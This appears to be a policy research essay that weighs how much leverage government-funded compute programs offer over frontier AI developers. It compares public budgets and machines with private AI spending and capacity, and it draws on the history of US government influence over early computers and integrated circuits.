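# How much leverage public compute offers over frontier AI developers

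## What is public compute, and what would count as leverage?

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialized chips in data centers, and private companies own most of those chips. Public compute is compute that a government owns, pays for or subsidizes and makes available to users. Governments have offered it for decades, mainly to scientists who needed supercomputers for weather forecasting, physics and other heavy calculation. In the past few years, many have set up programs specifically for AI.

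A government that hands out something valuable can ask for something in return. Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, recommend that governments explore conditions on access to public compute, such as safety testing or open publication of results. It is less clear that such conditions could affect frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, treat the allocation of compute as a way to steer AI, since a government can speed up the projects it prefers by giving them more of it. The opposing view is that public programs are too small for the largest companies to notice. Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*,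 put the main US program for researchers at roughly 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while OpenAI ended that year with the equivalent of about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in the industry.)

### Why frontier models need so much compute

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, the developer's software sets these numbers by feeding the model text or other data, measuring how far off its predictions are, adjusting the parameters slightly, and repeating the process many times. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each fragment of text, so doubling both the size of the model and the amount of data takes four times the compute. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020,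 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion fragments, which took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, more than a thousand times as many. Its training run was the largest that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026.

An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ such operations a second. At that rate, Grok 4's training run would take a single chip some 16,000 years, or a hundred thousand chips about two months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* shows that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

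The final training run uses only part of a developer's compute. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, Epoch AI estimates, and in 2025 about half of all the company's compute went to inference, which means running finished models for users. Many models now also work through a problem at length before they answer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this practice as widespread among developers. A company with a billion users needs chips continuously, so a grant of supercomputer time for three or six months can help with an experiment but cannot keep a product running.

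### Units

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real workloads run below peak speed, which the unit doesn't account for.

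A GPU-hour is the use of one AI chip for one hour. Commercial clouds charge by the GPU-hour, and public programs often ration by it. The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR), for example, offered between 50,000 and 150,000 GPU-hours over six months to its larger projects, according to the government's guidance page, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. The upper figure is equivalent to about 34 chips running without a break for those six months.

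The usual unit for whole data centers is the gigawatt (GW), or one billion watts, enough for roughly a million American homes. The chips draw only about half of a site's power, and the rest goes to the servers around them, cooling and other overheads. A gigawatt also supports more computing as chips improve. According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI had about half a million H100-equivalents per gigawatt at the end of 2023 and about 0.9 million two years later.

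### How developers get compute

A developer can own its chips, rent them from a hyperscaler, or rent them from a smaller cloud company that specializes in AI. The hyperscalers are Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, the largest owners of cloud services and data centers. Epoch AI's estimates show how five leading developers combine these options.

| Developer | Main source of compute | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
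|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rents, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | Uses chips of its parent company, Google | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | Rents, chiefly from Amazon and Google | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Uses chips of its parent company, Meta, which also rents | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
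| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Owns most of its chips | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

CoreWeave is one of the smaller AI clouds. These categories overlap, since Microsoft rents capacity from smaller clouds and passes it on to customers, and competitors rent to one another. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a deal in which Anthropic took over all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. xAI had built it in Memphis for its own use. The analysis also finds that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Every supplier in the table is a private company.

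### The forms of public compute

The oldest form of public compute is a supercomputer that the state pays for and a public institution runs. The University of Bristol operates a recent example, Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 Nvidia superchips and is the most powerful public compute facility in the UK.

A research resource, by contrast, is an office and an application portal through which researchers request time on machines that may have many different owners. The best-known case is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States, which Nagar and Eaves measured. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) runs it, and in September 2026 NSF counted more than 800 research projects since the pilot began in 2024, with over 25 private partners. Some of those partners, including Microsoft and Nvidia, donate cloud credits and other resources. *Computing Commons* reports that private contributions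 to the pilot were worth more than twice the federal money. The program's donors therefore include some of the companies that a government might hope to influence.

Vouchers leave the machines entirely in private hands. The government pays part of a user's bill at a commercial cloud, as several Chinese cities do for AI startups and researchers. *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024) reports that these vouchers cut costs by 40 to 50 percent. Shenzhen's program covers up to half of a company's compute costs from an annual budget of 500 million yuan, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026).

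In a shared facility, public and private partners build or run the machine together. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, is a partnership between the university, Intel and Dell. It has 1,024 Intel chips.

These forms overlap. Isambard-AI and Dawn, for instance, both belong to AIRR, which allocates time on them by application. When attaching conditions, the main difference is what the government can take away. The operator of a supercomputer can stop a user's work on the machine, while a city that issues vouchers can only stop paying, after which the user may carry on in the same data center at full price. Davies and Vipra similarly warn that subsidies for commercial compute give public institutions less control over the infrastructure and what users do with it.

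### What governments can ask for

A condition is something a recipient must do, or refrain from doing, in return for public support. Four kinds come up most often in debates about frontier AI:

- Safety testing requires the developer to check a model for dangerous abilities or failures, or to let outsiders do so, before releasing it.
- Openness requires the developer to publish its findings, or to share the trained model itself.
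- Security requires the developer to protect its models and data centers against theft and intrusion.
- Government access requires the developer to let officials examine or use the model, sometimes before the public can.

Of these conditions, openness is the most common in existing programs. Davies and Vipra found in their interviews that most jurisdictions were exploring conditions of some kind, most often open publication and particular licenses. Claims on a company's profits or shares were rare, which fits programs that mostly serve basic research. Conditions can also get stricter as grants get larger. GovAI, a research center on AI governance, proposed early in the planning of NAIRR that access to larger amounts of compute should require additional review.

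The same condition can burden some recipients much more than others. Academics publish as part of their job, but a frontier developer that published its training methods would be giving them to its competitors. Davies and Vipra therefore warn that overly strict requirements could deter valuable research.

### Three tests of leverage

Leverage here means the ability to make a developer do something burdensome that it would not otherwise have done, by offering or withholding a resource. A government has leverage only when the developer wants the resource, cannot easily get it elsewhere, and changes its conduct to keep it.

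Wanting the resource means wanting the particular machine or subsidy on offer. Every frontier developer wants more compute, but public machines are often the wrong kind. ARCHER2, a British national supercomputer, runs entirely on general-purpose processors, which suit scientific simulation but serve AI research poorly. Some of Davies and Vipra's interviewees now consider that design a bad bet. Even a machine with suitable chips may come with short allocations or an application process that a company in a hurry won't tolerate.

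How easily a developer can get compute elsewhere depends on price, delay and quantity. Sastry and colleagues point out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, whereas a chip is a physical object that its owner can keep from others. A government can therefore withhold compute in principle, but in practice it can withhold only the part it controls, and a developer with a commercial supplier loses little by refusing the government's conditions. Few people want the state to cut off the domestic commercial supply as well. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, calls it senseless to try to deny compute to the domestic economy.

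The test of changed conduct is the hardest to apply because it requires comparing what the developer did with what it would have done anyway. Good evidence would be that a company delayed a release, ran a test it had not planned, or disclosed information it had previously kept to itself. Leverage also depends on timing. A government cannot take back GPU-hours that a developer has already used, so a promise about how the finished model will be released constrains the developer only while it hopes for more compute or is bound by a contract.

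The same tests apply to other things a government can offer. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) lists physical protection for data centers, secure energy, land and faster permits as possible rewards for companies that cooperate on oversight.

### Regulation, and people who would have complied anyway

A condition on a grant applies only to developers who accept the grant, and the usual penalty for breaking it is losing the grant. A regulation applies whether or not a developer accepts anything from the government. For example, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required US developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests.

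Some proposals fall between offering public compute and regulating developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that governments make access to the latest AI chips conditional on joining a regulatory scheme. Sastry and colleagues discuss a "compute reserve", in which governments would buy most or all of the leading chips and then resell them or rent out time on them, as an option with serious drawbacks, including the power it would give to whoever ran it. Both ideas take the form of an offer, but a developer that declined would have to leave the frontier, so the offer would work much like a license. This leverage would come from controlling nearly the whole supply of advanced chips, far more than any existing public compute program controls.

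A condition also gives no leverage over people who would have met it anyway. Nagar and Eaves report that companies may use EuroHPC, the European Union's network of shared supercomputers, if they commit to publishing their results. A firm that already planned to publish gives up nothing by agreeing, so a program could have full compliance without changing anyone's behavior.

Such a program may still be worthwhile. A university team that studies how models fail will probably produce more research if it gets extra GPU-hours, and this is part of what Sastry and colleagues mean by steering AI through allocation. OpenAI or Anthropic might adopt the results, but they would be free to ignore them.

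## How do public compute budgets compare with private spending?

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect $720–740 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Most national public compute programs total less than 1 percent of that sum, even when several years of public funding are compared with this single year of private spending. The ratio is only a crude guide to leverage, because frontier developers use only part of what these four companies build and much of the public money does not buy compute.

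### What the hyperscalers spend

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the four companies' forecasts for the year and their spending from July to September. Microsoft's figure for the quarter comes from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

| Company | Forecast capex, 2026 | Spent, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
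| Microsoft | $170 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion | $210 billion |

The quarter's total was 84 percent higher than a year earlier. By the end of September the four had spent over $515 billion, so they would need to spend at least another $200 billion by the end of December to meet their forecasts.

The companies' own results support this. Amazon (2026) reported that its purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion in the twelve months to September, mainly because of AI. Meta (2026) forecast spending of $130–145 billion in July and has since raised the lower end to $135 billion. The companies define spending slightly differently. For example, Meta's forecast includes principal payments on finance leases, while Amazon's $220 billion forecast is for cash spending.

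Some of this money has nothing to do with AI models. Amazon's total includes spending on robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion it spent in the third quarter. But capex excludes data centers that a company leases. Meta, for example, holds only a 20 percent share in two projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will pay rent on them from 2028 and 2029. The total also leaves out Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI expected industry-wide AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026.

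Investors have started to worry about the cost. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capex, was $62 billion over the past twelve months, down 70 percent from a year earlier, and Amazon's was negative $42.4 billion. The companies still expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. Even if they halved their spending, it would be many times what any government has set aside for compute.

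### How much of it reaches frontier developers

Hyperscaler capex doesn't appear in the accounts of a developer that rents its chips, so the developer's compute bill is a better measure of what a public offer would have to compete with. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Press reports put its 2025 cloud bill at $16 billion.

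Anthropic reportedly spent just over 40 percent as much on compute as OpenAI in 2025, which would be roughly $7 billion. It spent about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and a reported $6 billion in the second. Anthropic's deal to rent Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 costs up to $15 billion a year, about twice what it spent on all its compute in 2025.

These bills overlap with the capex in the table. When OpenAI rents a server from Microsoft, its payments help Microsoft recover money already counted as capex, so adding the two would count the same server twice.

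The hyperscalers also have many other uses for their chips. Epoch AI estimates from a series of rough figures that the five leading developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but probably only 12 to 16 million were running, because installation takes time. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million, or about 20 to 30 percent of those running. The hyperscalers also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, which might add 5 percentage points to that share.

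Google's and Meta's shares are harder to estimate. The two companies own about a third of the world's AI compute, but Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Outside analysts thought that in mid-2025 about half of Meta's was running recommender systems, which choose the posts and ads people see. Epoch AI therefore assigns the two companies' frontier labs about 15 percent of the world total. All the labs' shares add up to between 35 and 50 percent, so "less than half" is only a best guess.

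The remaining compute already serves smaller AI companies, open models, image and video generation, biology and many other uses. But much of it is for rent, and a frontier developer with enough money can outbid the other customers, as OpenAI and Anthropic have been doing. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025.

### What governments have committed

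The United States has several easily confused programs. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run an operations center for NAIRR, the research resource that gives academics access to AI chips. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, gives the term as five years, an average of $7 million a year. The award covers operations, management and coordination but no infrastructure, so none of it buys chips, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of NSF's call for proposals. NSF has also announced a $100 million program of state and regional hubs that will widen researchers' access to compute and data.

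Neither sum is the full cost of NAIRR, which also relies on existing public machines and company donations. The broadest relevant figure comes from the Association of American Universities' *NSF Brief February 2026*, which puts NSF's spending on AI researchers and infrastructure at $700 million a year. That includes training people as well as providing machines. In 2023, a federal task force proposed $2.6 billion over six years for a full version of NAIRR, but Congress had still not authorized one when NSF invited bids for the operations center, as reported in FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million*.

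Reports have also mentioned a $400 million increase for NAIRR, but NSF's announcement of the operations center doesn't mention it, so the table below leaves it out. Such an increase would be striking when the administration is proposing to cut NSF's budget. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* reports that the administration requested about $4 billion for all of NSF in 2027, less than half of the $8.75 billion that Congress provided for 2026. Congress rejected a similar cut the year before.

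Far more money is going to the Genesis Mission, a federal initiative to speed up science with AI. In July 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios announced federal commitments of more than $5 billion (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). The Department of Energy named the first 278 research projects at the same event, so the total is a budget for science, and compute is only one item in it. Some of the money may also have been moved from other research, since Kratsios said the same week that federal science funding overall would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

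A more direct measure of public hardware is the administration's request for $1.2 billion in 2027 for seven AI supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. The figure appears in a budget newsletter, *PRESIDENT RELEASES FY 27 BUDGET REQUEST*.

The other figures in the table are totals that governments announced in 2024 and 2025, converted to dollars at roughly the exchange rates of the time. Britain set out its plans in the *UK Compute Roadmap*, Canada in its 2024 federal budget and South Korea in a supplementary budget. The European Commission, the Indian cabinet and the Japanese government announced the rest. Governments often revise such totals. The table leaves out China and the Gulf states, where state money is hard to separate from company money.

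| Program | Amount | Announced | Period covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: NAIRR Operations Center | $35 million | September 2026 | Five years | Bruch |
| US: State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs | $100 million | August 2026 | Program total | NSF |
| US: Genesis Mission | Over $5 billion | July 2026 | Program total | Burt |
| US: seven AI supercomputers | $1.2 billion (requested) | April 2026 | Fiscal year 2027 | *PRESIDENT RELEASES FY 27 BUDGET REQUEST* |
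| UK: AIRR and a national supercomputer in Edinburgh | Up to £2 billion ($2.7 billion) | July 2025 | To 2030 | *UK Compute Roadmap* |
| EU: fund for AI gigafactories | €20 billion ($21 billion) | February 2025 | Program total | European Commission |
| Canada: sovereign compute strategy | C$2 billion ($1.5 billion) | April 2024 | Five years | 2024 federal budget |
| India: IndiaAI Mission | ₹104 billion ($1.25 billion) | March 2024 | Five years | Indian cabinet |
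| Japan: support for AI and semiconductors | ¥10 trillion ($65 billion) | November 2024 | To fiscal year 2030 | Japanese government |
| South Korea: purchase of AI chips | ₩1.46 trillion ($1.1 billion) | May 2025 | One year | Supplementary budget |

The two largest amounts in the table include more than public spending on compute. Japan's ¥10 trillion is mainly industrial policy for chip manufacturing, and part of it consists of loans and guarantees. The EU's €20 billion is for gigafactories, very large data centers for training AI, and the Commission hopes to raise it from both private and public sources. India's total also pays for datasets, training and support for startups, with a little under half going to compute. South Korea's figure is the closest to spending on compute alone, since the money was for buying about 13,000 advanced chips.

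### Making the comparison fair

The programs in the table would total about $100 billion if they spent all their money. Without Japan, the total would be about $34 billion, or roughly 5 percent of what the four companies expect to spend in 2026. At their third-quarter pace, the companies spend that much in 15 days. This comparison favors governments because it counts several years of their money at once. Spread evenly, the British program comes to about $0.5 billion a year, Canada's to $0.3 billion and India's to $0.25 billion.

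Announced budgets overstate public spending on compute because governments announce more than they spend. In August 2024, Britain's new Labour government dropped £1.3 billion of computing projects that its predecessor had promised, including an exascale supercomputer in Edinburgh, which would have performed at least a billion billion calculations a second. In June 2025, the government promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, so a total based on announcements would count that machine twice. Canada's 2025 budget likewise announced about C$926 million for public AI infrastructure, but most of it came from money the government had already set aside.

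Company forecasts can change too. Microsoft cut its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion in October because other firms were late delivering capacity. But the companies had already spent most of the year's money by then, and many of their future plans are under contract. At the end of September, Google had committed to buy $924 billion of goods and services in future years, along with $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations.

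Capex and rent are hard to compare because a company records the full price of a server when it buys it, while a customer who rents that server pays over time. Google expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years and its data centers between seven and 40. In the third quarter, servers and networking made up about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure. If the same split held for all four companies, their 2026 capex would cost roughly $85–115 billion a year over the life of the equipment, before electricity and staff. OpenAI's $50 billion bill is roughly half of that annual cost, compared with about 7 percent of the full $730 billion.

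The right comparison depends on the form public compute takes. When a government buys a supercomputer, hyperscaler capex is a fair comparison, because both are purchase prices. When it pays part of a startup's cloud bill, its spending should be compared with what a frontier developer pays to rent compute. Governments look less insignificant by the second measure. If the Genesis Mission's entire $5 billion were spent in one year on compute for a single company, it would cover a tenth of OpenAI's bill for 2026, and it would have covered most of Anthropic's for 2025. No government has proposed anything like this, and Anthropic's bill has since grown so much that $5 billion would have covered less than three months of it in spring 2026.

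### Comparing the machines

Budgets don't show how much computing the money buys, so the next table compares capacity in H100-equivalents. It lists some well-known public machines alongside OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 and Colossus 1, an example of a large private data center.

| Computing capacity | H100-equivalents, approximate | Share of OpenAI's total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, all sites, end of 2025 | 1,700,000 | 100% |
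| Colossus 1, Memphis (private) | 300,000 | 18% |
| El Capitan, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, US | 44,000 | 2.6% |
| JUPITER, Jülich, Germany | 24,000 | 1.4% |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol, UK | 5,400 | 0.3% |
| NAIRR, US | 5,000 | 0.3% |

El Capitan was the world's fastest supercomputer for scientific calculation at the end of 2025. It is mainly used to simulate nuclear weapons, so the government could offer only a fraction of it to anyone else. Measuring it in H100-equivalents also understates its scientific value, because it excels at high-precision arithmetic, which physicists need but AI developers mostly don't.

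OpenAI's total is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated it from the electrical capacity of the data centers OpenAI rents. By OpenAI's own account, that capacity tripled during 2024, from 0.2 GW to 0.6 GW, and roughly tripled again during 2025, to 1.9 GW. The estimate probably excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including those might raise the total by 25 percent, and by 50 percent at most.

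Public machines are getting bigger as well. In October 2025, the US Department of Energy announced Solstice, a system of 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips that Nvidia and Oracle are to build at Argonne. It would have around 240,000 H100-equivalents, five times as many as El Capitan and about a seventh of what OpenAI had at the time. Britain plans to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030, which would give it about 110,000 H100-equivalents if the starting point is roughly the size of Isambard-AI.

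Frontier developers will keep adding compute while these machines are being built. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's capacity to grow about fourfold again in 2026, to nearly 7 million H100-equivalents. Solstice would equal less than 4 percent of that capacity.

OpenAI's spending also gives a rough idea of how much capacity public money could rent. In 2025 the company paid about $16 billion for an average of about 900,000 H100-equivalents, or about $18,000 a year for each. At that rate, $5 billion would rent about 280,000 H100-equivalents for one year, or 55,000 for five years. The larger amount would be a serious resource even for a frontier developer, while the smaller would be useful mainly to universities and smaller companies. A government that wanted to interest OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore do better to concentrate its money than to spread it over many years and hundreds of projects,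 as most public programs are meant to do.

### How the private share grew

Governments once owned most of the largest machines used for AI. Summit, for example, which opened at Oak Ridge in 2018, was for a time the world's fastest supercomputer. Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share of AI supercomputer capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. Public capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 each year over this period, while private capacity grew by a factor of 2.7.

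At those rates, the ratio of private to public capacity rises by half every year. A private share of 80 percent is a ratio of four to one, and two more years of the same growth would raise it to nine to one, or a private share of 90 percent. To keep its present share, the public sector would have to increase its growth from 80 percent a year to 170 percent.

Epoch AI built the estimate from a list of individual computing clusters. It recorded each cluster's owner, sector, opening date, and number and type of chips, drawing on company statements, news reports and other public sources. When the number of chips was unpublished, it often estimated the number from the site's power capacity. It also noted how certain each entry was and put clusters with mixed ownership in a separate category.

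The list's main weakness is its coverage, which its compilers estimated in 2025 at only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Governments tend to announce their scientific machines, while companies have commercial reasons not to disclose theirs, so most of the missing clusters are probably private. In that case, the true private share would be above 80 percent. Secret military and intelligence systems would lower that share, but they would have to be enormous to make much difference.

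A separate dataset, which tracks chip sales instead of clusters, supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI finds from these sales that the five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The remaining 29 percent includes CoreWeave and the other smaller clouds, SpaceXAI, nearly all Chinese companies and many ordinary businesses, so governments must own only a small part of it. The dataset covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon but omits Intel's, which some public supercomputers use but which are too few to matter much.

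### Sovereign AI

However, about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to what the company calls sovereign AI, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia is by far the largest seller of AI chips, so if governments owned everything in that category, their share of the world's compute would be growing quickly.

Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for any computing project that a government outside the United States supports or facilitates to further its national interests. The support can be a subsidy, a loan, a site, a power connection or a promise to be a customer. A company then usually buys the chips and runs the data center, and Epoch AI concludes that companies own most of the sovereign projects. Many of these companies are smaller cloud providers, so the same chips can be counted as sovereign AI in one estimate and as private cloud capacity in another.

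In India's program, roughly speaking, private cloud companies own the chips, and the government pays part of the price when approved researchers and startups rent them. South Korea's government paid for its own chips in 2025 but placed them with domestic cloud companies to operate. The Saudi buyer, Humain, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, so the government can direct how the company uses the chips.

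Some of these projects will also serve the American developers. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is building a campus with several US partners. Plans for the campus include Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster for OpenAI. The Emirati government backs the project, which will add to the compute that OpenAI can obtain without applying to a public program.

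## How did the US government lose the influence it had over early computing?

In the 1950s, the US government paid for about 60 percent of the research and development (R&D) at American computer makers. In 1962, it bought practically every integrated circuit, or microchip, that American companies sold. By around 1980, it was paying for 13 percent of the R&D and buying about a tenth of the chips. The government had kept buying, but other customers' orders had grown much faster. While it was the main customer, it could tell companies what to build and make them share designs with rivals. When it tried to steer the chip industry again in the 1980s, Intel and some other leading companies declined to take part.

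### The first customer

The US Army paid almost $800,000 for ENIAC, an electronic computer that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania finished in 1945. *Military Roots*, a chapter of the economist Kenneth Flamm's book *Creating the Computer* (1988), reports that federal agencies were spending $15–20 million a year on developing computers by 1950. It also reports that about eighty organizations built computers in the United States during that decade, and that in most cases the military or a defense contractor paid for or bought the first machine.

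Private investors saw little future in the computer business. After the war, the Navy wanted to keep its codebreaking engineers together, so it asked National Cash Register (NCR), which had housed much of their work, to continue making codebreaking machines. NCR refused because it wanted to return to selling office equipment. Seventeen companies then declined to invest in a new firm for the engineers. When a backer with Navy connections agreed to fund the firm, Engineering Research Associates, the Navy bent its contracting rules to give it work. The firm made an estimated 80 percent, by value, of the computers sold in the United States through 1952.

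Such a firm could hardly refuse the Navy anything. IBM had more freedom because it already had a profitable business in punched-card machines. *Computing the American Way* traces most of the big computer makers, including IBM, Burroughs and NCR, to the office-machine industry of the late 19th century.

Government orders helped bring IBM into computers. Its managers doubted that businesses would want the machines, but the company developed its first, the 701, during the Korean War because it expected to sell about twenty for defense work. The decision to build the 650 was harder. According to *US vs IBM Exhibit 14971* (1980), a document from a later antitrust case, two of IBM's departments forecast no sales. A third expected to sell 200, mostly to scientists and engineers, and the company's federal sales office in Washington added 50. IBM went ahead and eventually built about 1,800. The 50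 expected government orders were a tiny share of that total, but they mattered when IBM was deciding whether enough customers existed.

### SAGE

The largest order of the decade was for SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), a network of computers that tracked aircraft by radar so that the Air Force could intercept Soviet bombers. A laboratory at MIT oversaw the project, and IBM built the computers. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), each of the 23 command centers had two computers, one running and one on standby. IBM built 56, earned over $500 million, and had 7,000 to 8,000 employees on the project at its peak.

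According to IBM, SAGE brought in 80 percent of its computing revenue between 1952 and 1955. But computing was only part of IBM's business. The company's total revenue in 1956 was $700 million (American Heritage, 2025), more than it earned from the entire SAGE project.

Federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's R&D in the 1950s and still paid for about 35 percent in 1963. IBM also learned a great deal from the work. It built the computers for the SAGE air-defense system, using a new kind of fast, reliable memory developed at MIT, and drew on the project for SABRE, the airline reservation system it began marketing in 1964.

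### Apollo and Minuteman

An integrated circuit combines many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first in 1958, without government money. At the time, the armed services were funding several other ways to shrink electronics, none of which became the standard. One Army program alone cost $26 million, according to *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a study of the industry published by the RAND Corporation.

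Commercial buyers were wary of the new chips. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company, decided not to use them in its System/360 computers. But in 1962, NASA announced that the guidance computer for its Apollo moon missions would use integrated circuits, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile. The Computer History Museum's *Aerospace systems are the first applications for ICs in computers* reports that the Apollo computer program used 200,000 chips at $20–30 each, a total of $4–6 million. By 1965, Minuteman was an even larger buyer.

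These orders led companies to spend far more than the government did. Mowery's *Federal policy and the development of semiconductors, computer hardware, and computer software* compares the prospect of a big contract to a prize that Texas Instruments was willing to invest its own funds to win. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor, the chip's other inventor, estimated in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that $2 million of initial government money had grown into about $100 million of R&D.

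Large orders also made the chips cheaper. Each time a company doubled the total number of chips it had made, its production cost per chip fell by 20 to 30 percent. Five doublings would cut the cost by between two-thirds and five-sixths, enough to attract customers who would never have paid the military's price.

### What the government got in return

As the main customer, the government could set technical direction through its specifications. The armed services wanted components that worked across a wider range of temperatures than those made of germanium, the usual material. They paid about twice what private buyers paid for semiconductors in the mid-to-late 1950s, and their demand helped move the industry to silicon. When the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore invited bids for a supercomputer in 1955, it required companies to use transistors instead of vacuum tubes.

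The military also required a company that sold it a chip to find a second American firm able to make an identical one, so that trouble at one factory wouldn't stop a missile program. Mowery writes that companies complied by exchanging designs and enough manufacturing knowledge for the copies to match. This is the clearest case of a purchasing condition that made firms give something valuable to a competitor. But the rule may have been less of a burden than it seems, since Slomovic finds that many companies welcomed it because customers were more willing to buy a small firm's new chip if a large one made it too.

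Research funding spread knowledge of how to build computers more widely. The Army and Navy helped pay for a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and the funding contracts named five other centers that would receive the working drawings and build copies. Engineers in Sweden, Israel, Australia and the Soviet Union built unofficial copies.

Security rules had the opposite purpose, and companies tried harder to avoid them. A company founded by ENIAC's inventors, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, failed a security clearance in 1948 and missed several important government contracts before officials cleared it. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, feared that the military would classify the transistor and keep it off the commercial market. Because Bell Labs had developed the transistor without government money, it could wait to tell the military until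 a week before announcing it.

### The 1956 consent decrees

Some of the sharing in these industries came from antitrust law. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1949 and settled in 1956 through a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. AT&T confined its business to telecommunications and licensed its semiconductor patents at nominal rates to anyone who asked, usually in exchange for access to the licensee's patents.

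IBM settled a separate suit in January 1956 and had to license its patents at low royalties. The decree's definitions, quoted in *US vs IBM Exhibit 14971*, included computers that store their own instructions, so the decree covered IBM's new business as well as its punched-card machines. Mowery thinks the suit probably also made IBM less willing to pursue companies that infringed its patents.

In AT&T's case, pressure from government purchasing is hard to separate from pressure from the lawsuit. Bell Labs held a large symposium on the transistor in 1951, and the military distributed 3,000 copies of the proceedings at public expense. But AT&T was already facing the lawsuit and had good reason to look generous. By contrast, the second-supplier rule came only from purchasing, and the IBM decree came only from the courts.

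Purchasing conditions weakened as companies found other customers, because a company could escape a condition by giving up the sale. AT&T and IBM could not escape their decrees this way, and as the commercial market grew, the patents they had to license became more useful to others.

### How the government's share fell

The table combines R&D figures from Flamm, in *The Federal Partnership with U.S. Industry in U.S. Computer Research*, with sales figures from Mowery and Slomovic.

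| Federal share of | Early figure | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Computer makers' R&D | About 60% (1950s) | About 33% (mid-1960s), 22% (1975), 13% (1980), 0.4% (1997) |
| Sales of the most powerful class of computers | Over 40% (1972) | 13% (1980) |
| Semiconductor shipments | 48% (1960) | 28% (1965), 12% (1977) |
| Integrated circuit shipments | 100% (1962) | 72% (1965), 37% (1968), 10% (1978) |

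The federal share of computers of all sizes installed in the United States fell early, to no more than a tenth by 1966.

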